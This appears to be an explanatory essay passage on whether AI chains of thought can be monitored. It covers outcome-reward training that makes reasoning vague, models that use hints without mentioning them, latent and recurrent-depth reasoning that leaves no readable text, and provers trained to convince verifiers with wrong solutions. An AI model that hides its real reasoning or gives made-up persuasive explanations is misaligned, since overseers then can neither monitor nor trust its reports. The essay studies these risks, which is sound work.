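A chain of thought can be clear and still play no part in producing the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) presents separate tests for whether a model uses its written reasoning and whether someone else could check it.

For the first test, they cut the chain of thought short at different points and made the model answer immediately. Let p(k) be the probability it gives its eventual answer after the first k tokens of reasoning, and p(T) the probability after all T tokens. The score is:

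causal importance = average difference between p(k) and p(T), over all k

The researchers measured the difference with a standard statistic. If the model is already sure of its answer before it writes anything, the score is close to zero and the reasoning probably doesn't affect the answer.

For the second test, they removed the answer from the text and gave the rest to another model. If that model reached the same answer with and without seeing the original question, the reasoning counted as sufficient. This test is easy to pass because the text doesn't have to contain every step.

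They then trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. Causal importance fell for 19 of them and sufficiency for 17. On one puzzle about rearranging a grid of numbers, the model got more answers right, but its reasoning became a vague plan with no intermediate steps.

On puzzles where both scores ended up very low, the researchers found that a version of the model that answered directly was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than one that reasoned in writing. On the other puzzles, written reasoning improved accuracy by about 18 points. A model may therefore write vague reasoning because it has found a shortcut that doesn't depend on writing.

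When the researchers added a reward for either causal importance or sufficiency, both scores generally improved and accuracy stayed about the same. In another experiment, they used eight kinds of puzzle on which the model's reasoning had scored close to zero. They first showed the model explanations written by a stronger model, without the final answers, and then trained it as before. Its accuracy reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of explanations, compared with about 30% without any.

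These are small models and artificial puzzles, so the same rewards might reduce performance more in a model that runs a company. The rewards also don't guarantee that the text gives the whole truth. *TRACE* (2026) describes earlier studies in which researchers gave models a hint about the answer. The models often used the hint but mentioned it less than half the time. A trace can leave out the most important reason even if everything in it is clear and relevant.

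*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models do some reasoning that they never write down. Only a small part of a model's internal activity is in a form that it can readily put into words. People may easily understand some of the unwritten steps once researchers find them, but no chain of thought records everything that influences an answer.

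### Reasoning without words

Written reasoning may also limit what a model can do. A token chosen from a list of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits of information. The model's internal state at that moment contains thousands of numbers, and the token leaves out most of that detail.

In latent reasoning, a model feeds its internal state back in as input instead of writing a token, so an owner has no text of that reasoning to read. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes two examples. COCONUT gradually replaces written steps with internal ones during training, and CODI learns to compress written reasoning into a few internal states.

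Some latent reasoning methods, in which a model reasons in its internal states instead of in words, now do better than written reasoning in tests. *Latent Thought Flow* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method beat ordinary chains of thought. The method was also 9.5% more accurate than strong latent methods and used 27.2% less reasoning, but those figures compare it with other latent methods, so they don't measure how much a model loses by writing its reasoning down. According to *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026), most studies have used small models. Its own tests go up to 8 billion parameters, still far smaller than the leading models. The study also identified some of what the internal states meant and improved the model's answers by adjusting them, so people may be able to understand some of the reasoning a model does without words.

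As far as outsiders know, the leading AI companies haven't adopted anything this extreme. But in September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a related technique called recurrent depth. The model runs its internal state through some of the same layers several times before it writes the next token. This lets it do more computation between tokens, so it may need to write less down.

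OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that Astra's depth, the amount of sequential computation it can do for each token, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In the example with 1,000 calculations, a model with twice the depth would still have to write down at least four results, instead of nine. Adding layers to an ordinary model, without loops, would also reduce how much it has to write.

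The main attraction of recurrent depth seems to be price. Hashim explains that it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, Kahn (2026) reports that many businesses were already complaining about the high cost of the most advanced models. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further.

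How far the technique can go depends on whether adding more loops keeps improving the model. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra has only three or four, and points out that the technique is much less worrying if more wouldn't help. In its first response, OpenAI didn't say how much recurrent depth had improved Astra's performance. Companies clearly face some commercial pressure to have models write less down, but the public evidence doesn't show that keeping a leading model's reasoning readable would make it much less capable.

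In a statement quoted by Reece (2026) in *Astra*, Pachocki wrote that the ability to monitor chains of thought was fragile and "trending in a negative direction", for reasons that don't depend on changes like this one.

### Explaining a plan with complicated reasons

The furniture company could try Kim and Lee's method by having one AI find the best warehouse plan and another explain it to the directors. But grade-school problems have short solutions because people design them that way. If the case for a new site rests on thousands of small correlations, it may have no short explanation.

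The translator could then give the directors a report that nobody can follow, state that it has no good explanation, or make up a simple one. Training that rewards convincing explanations makes a made-up explanation more likely. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier, it often learned to write wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Kim and Lee's translator also had to defend every answer the solver gave, although about 43% were wrong.

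In both experiments, the researchers trained the verifier on problems with known answers, but no company has thousands of past warehouse moves for which it knows the best choice. Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less useful where correct answers are hard to collect, though a verifier trained on easier subjects might still help.

The company would also do better to ask for explanations of several plans. Suppose the AI's three best plans would save €1 million, €950,000 and €900,000 a year, and only the third has an explanation the directors can follow. If the translator tries to explain only the first plan, the directors reject it and save nothing. If it tries to explain all three, they can choose the third, and the requirement costs them €100,000 a year instead of €1 million.

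The explanation might be that the third site has lower rent. The directors can check this, and if the saving is large enough, it justifies the move even if the AI chose the site for some other reason. But if the AI chose it because a measure of profit leaves out the drivers' fatigue, a memo about rent won't reveal the problem. The directors could raise the site's rent in the AI's data and ask for a new recommendation. If the AI still recommends the site without its rent advantage, rent didn't decide the choice.
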